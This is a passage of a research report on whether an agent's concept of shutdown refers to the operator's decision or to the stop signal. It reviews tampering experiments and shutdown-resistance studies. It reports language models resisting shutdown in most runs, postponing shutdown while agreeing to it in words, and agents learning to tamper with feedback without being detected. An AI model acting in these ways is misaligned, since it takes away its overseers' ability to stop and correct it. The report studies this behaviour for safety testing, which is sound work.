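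Another way is to add a third channel. Suppose the operator decides to stop the agent on 30% of occasions, and then presses a button, speaks and types. Each order independently fails to arrive 2% of the time, and none arrives without a decision. When no pulse arrives from the button, a typed order arrives on only about 0.8% of occasions. But when no pulse arrives and a spoken order does, a typed order arrives 98% of the time. The pulse can't explain why spoken and typed orders arrive together, but the decision can. With only two channels, the agent couldn't have ruled out the pulse in this way.

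Even so, the connection that the pulse leaves unexplained averages only about 0.05 bits, because the line is rarely silent after a decision. The agent could also replace the pulse with a summary such as "at least two of the three orders arrived". This summary tracks the decision more closely than any single channel, and adding channels would improve it further. By the theorem's standards, the summary may be almost as good as the decision itself.

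The signal and the operator's decision differ when the agent cuts all three channels, a situation the shared predictions don't cover. The agent can't determine from correlations in the record which of the two its concept should refer to in that case. It also needs to know what its own actions would change. Cutting the channels changes how many orders arrive but not what the operator has decided.

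## How to tell which shutdown concept an agent has

As long as signals follow decisions, an agent with a signal-based concept behaves like one with a decision-based concept. Suppose each agent does what its concept requires 99% of the time. A thousand ordinary stops would leave the odds between the two concepts unchanged, because both agents are equally likely to stop each time. Now suppose the operator has decided to stop the agent but the signal line is dead, and the agent knows both facts. Its behavior in that one case would shift the odds by a factor of 99, toward the decision-based concept if it stops and toward the signal-based concept if it continues.

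Testers therefore have to create such cases. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists strong assumptions under which behaviour can identify an agent's goal: nothing relevant is hidden, the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. Testers control only the design of the environments. The other assumptions are unlikely to hold for language models, so a test gives evidence of which shutdown concept a model has but doesn't prove it.

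### Four cases and a chance to tamper

Testers can vary the decision and the signal independently, which gives four cases. The table includes an agent that has no concept of shutdown and repeats what happened in the most similar past case. In its ordinary record, work stopped after a pulse and continued while the line was silent.

| Case | Signal-based agent | Decision-based agent | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
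| Decision and signal | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Neither | Works | Works | Works |
| Decision without signal | Works | Stops | Works |
| Signal without decision | Stops | Works | Stops |

The last two rows assume that the agent knows the facts, since a decision-based agent can also be misinformed. Testers therefore need to inform the agent without using the stop line, for example through a shift log that records the decision or a notice that engineers are testing the line. They should vary the method, because an agent that always learned about decisions from the log might have a concept that refers to log entries.

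The imitator matches the signal-based agent in all four cases, but the two behave differently when they can tamper with the line. If cutting the line saves a little power, as in the earlier example, the signal-based agent cuts it. The imitator leaves it alone because nobody in its record ever cut a line. The decision-based agent also leaves it alone, as long as it thinks a stop order is reasonably likely.

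An imitator can look like a decision-based agent if its record includes faults, such as times when the stop line was dead and operators halted the agent by hand. Testers would then need a fault unlike any in the record. They would also have to repeat the whole test after the agent learns how its stop line works, since an agent can pass while its world model is crude and fail once it has rebuilt the concept.

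### Yudkowsky's toy test

Yudkowsky's proposal on Arbital is for a "toy" demonstration, which would still be difficult, that an algorithm can learn a goal about the world instead of its sense data. The algorithm must meet five conditions:

- (a) It has a causal model of its environment.
- (b) It can learn concepts at any level of that model, including the level of sense data.
- (c) It can learn a goal concept and pursue it.
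- (d) It has the potential to deceive its own senses or make fake versions of objects.
- (e) It pursues only the real object, even when it has the option of deceiving itself.

To show that it wants strawberries, an agent would have to fetch one when it could just as easily hold a picture of one in front of its webcam. Conditions (b) and (d) matter because an agent that could not represent pixels, or could not reach the webcam, might fetch strawberries for lack of an alternative. For shutdown, the agent would have to let the operator's decision determine when it stops, even though it could represent the pulse and send or suppress it.

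### REALab and decoupled approval

The best-known early experiments of this kind used *REALab*, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built to study tampering. They count the shutdown problem as a tampering problem, although their experiments concern rewards. In ordinary simulations, a reward reaches the agent through a channel it can't touch, but in REALab the distance between two blocks encodes the reward, and the agent can move the blocks. The experimenters can therefore compare the true feedback with what the agent observes.

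In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. An agent that learned from rewards ignored the apples and went straight for the blocks. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator collected apples and ignored the blocks. A third agent, which learned from advice about the value of each action, collected apples until it came close to a block and then tampered.

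Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested a remedy. At each step, a supervisor rates how good an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, then learns only from that rating. If δ is the supervisor's true approval of the action in the question and c is the distortion from any tampering, the agent observes

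δ + c

Suppose working deserves a rating of 1, tampering deserves 0, and tampering adds 10 to any rating the agent receives. An agent that asks for a rating of the action it has just taken sees 10 for tampering and 1 for working, so it learns to tamper. If it instead asks for a rating of an action drawn separately from the one it takes, and it currently tampers half the time, the distortion averages 5 whichever action it asks about. Working then scores 6 on average and tampering scores 5, so the agent learns to work. Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds generally if tampering shifts all ratings in a given state by the same amount.

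The table gives their results for the apple task. "Secure feedback" means that the agent could not affect the feedback during training.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
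| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Imitation, secure feedback | 8% | 14.0 |
| Rewards, secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row had nothing to gain by disturbing the blocks, so its 6% rate is probably about how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The better version of decoupled approval had the same rate.

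The detector fired in 98% of episodes with a tampering agent it had not seen before, but an agent that trained against it learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes. Similarly, if designers trained an agent on the four cases until it passed, it could learn to pass them without learning the intended concept of shutdown.

These experiments separate the signal from what it reports, and they meet conditions (c) and (d), since the agents learned a task and could corrupt their feedback. They do not establish (a) or (b), because nobody examined whether the agents had a causal model or could form concepts at different levels of it. The agents meet condition (e) only in their outward behaviour. The imitating agents also collected apples and mostly left the blocks alone, so a low rate of tampering can't show that an agent's goal refers to apples. Decoupled approval removes the reward for tampering,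 but Uesato and colleagues do not expect it to make an agent actively avoid tampering that its supervisor can't recognise.

Kumar and colleagues call REALab a valid but incomplete test. Failure there is a reason to worry about using a method elsewhere, but a method that passes may still fail in the real world. The agents could finish the task without knowing that the blocks mattered, and some discovered tampering only when the experimenters placed the blocks near the apples. Uesato and colleagues also consider their assumption about equal shifts too strong for many real settings, because an action that raised only its own rating would violate it.

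### Later tests of tampering

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies a grid world that more closely resembles shutdown. A camera pointed at a hole ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. The agent is supposed to push in one box for a reward of 1, but it can block the camera's view and push in two. Each step reduces the reward by 0.01, so blocking the camera earns more reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

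Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. MONA instead trains an agent to maximise only the immediate reward for its next action, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful that action will be later. The MONA agent did not learn to block the camera, because its training gave it no reason to prepare for later rewards. So although the experiment separates the event, a box in the hole, from the camera's report of it, the agent's behaviour doesn't show what it took the end of the episode to mean. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that MONA does not prevent undesired behaviour that takes a single step, which could include cutting a stop line.

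*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets in which several measurements report whether an outcome occurred. A detector must tell real successes from cases where tampering made every measurement positive. These datasets test whether auditors can recognise a false signal, but not which concept an agent follows.

### Language models that expect to be shut down

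Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran the maths-problem experiment, described at the start of this report, on thirteen language models. Thorstad explains that they counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in about nine runs out of ten.

Clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but not equally in each model. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task. The rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

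Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), examined a similar task with a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if its next action was to request the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 7% of 1,000 runs, and in 84% when the prompt warned it to allow a shutdown. The researchers then told it that shutdown took precedence over all other instructions and that it should comply by continuing to request problems. Compliance rose to 100%, and stayed there when they added that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions worked in 500 runs each with o3 and o4-mini.

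Thorstad attributes this result to the explanation of how to comply, but the prompt also clarified which instruction had priority, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The explanation did address a real confusion, since Gemini had sometimes stopped making requests altogether because it thought that was how to accept a shutdown. The strict measure counted this as non-compliance, although the model was trying to do what the operators wanted. A tester's measure of compliance can therefore be a proximal correlate too.

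BlueDot published a one-week replication with o4-mini, in which the model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with the original prompts and in none of 100 with the clarified ones. With zero cases in 100 runs, the true rate could still be up to about 3%, and with zero in 1,000, up to about 0.3%. Google DeepMind does not claim that its instructions would work in every environment. One reader replied to the post that the models may still recognise that avoiding shutdown helps them finish the task, but give more weight to a clear instruction.

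Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Schlatter's results that models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The task involved no significant harm, it was one task in one study, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions could remove the resistance. These are good reasons to be cautious about predicting catastrophes, but three models resisted in most runs when they had not been told to comply, and users can't anticipate every conflict between a task and an order to stop.

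Neither experiment shows whether a model's concept of shutdown refers to the operators' decision or to the signal, because the shutdown notice always agreed with what the prompt presented as the operators' wishes. A model might disable a shutdown mechanism because its concept refers to that mechanism, because it cares more about the maths problems, or because it doubts the notice. In a third of Gemini's non-compliant runs without the advance warning, it considered in its reasoning whether the notice was part of the real puzzle. An agent whose concept refers to the decision might also carry on if it believed that nobody had really decided to stop it.

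### What ShutdownMod tests

The ShutdownMod tests by Biyani and colleagues cover many more situations. They took 50 recorded tasks or sessions from each of three collections: software repairs, command-line tasks, and developers' conversations with a coding assistant. They inserted six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, which gave 63,000 tests across the seven models. A model could check the signature, stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it.

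Non-compliance was most common in the command-line tasks, where Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7%. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% in any collection. In the conversations, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

A separate judge model classified the reasons models gave. On command-line tasks, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious and 22% put the task first. In the conversations, 18.5% accepted the order in words but chose the command to postpone it, which counted as non-compliance.

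These main tests measure only compliance, because every request was genuine and the supposed decision always came with a signal. The runs described earlier, with false notices planted in files, present a signal without a decision. The table compares them with runs that used genuine requests on the same collection of command-line tasks. Neither set of runs included a signature check.

| Model | Failed to stop for a genuine request | Stopped for a planted one |
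|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Models that obeyed genuine requests more often also tended to obey planted ones. We would expect this if the models differed mainly in how readily they believed a request. Since nobody told them which requests were planted, we can't tell from the results whether their concepts refer to the decision or the signal.

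A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Two other language models estimated the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged about 0.95 for the software repairs and 0.98 for the command-line tasks, but 0.79 for the developers' conversations, close to the 0.81 they gave real deployments in a separate set. These scores don't measure whether the tested models themselves recognised a test.

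Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that ShutdownMod does not test whether an agent would prevent a shutdown request. An agent that talked its operator out of making one would score as fully compliant. They suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where the agent could tamper with it.

Testers could adapt ShutdownMod to the two cases that separate the concepts. To test how a model responds to a signal when the operator hasn't decided to stop it, they could plant a request that the signature check exposes as false and see whether the model continues its task. They could also withhold the request and let the model find reliable evidence, while working, that the operator had ordered a stop but the message had failed to arrive. A model with a decision-based concept should then stop without waiting for the message.
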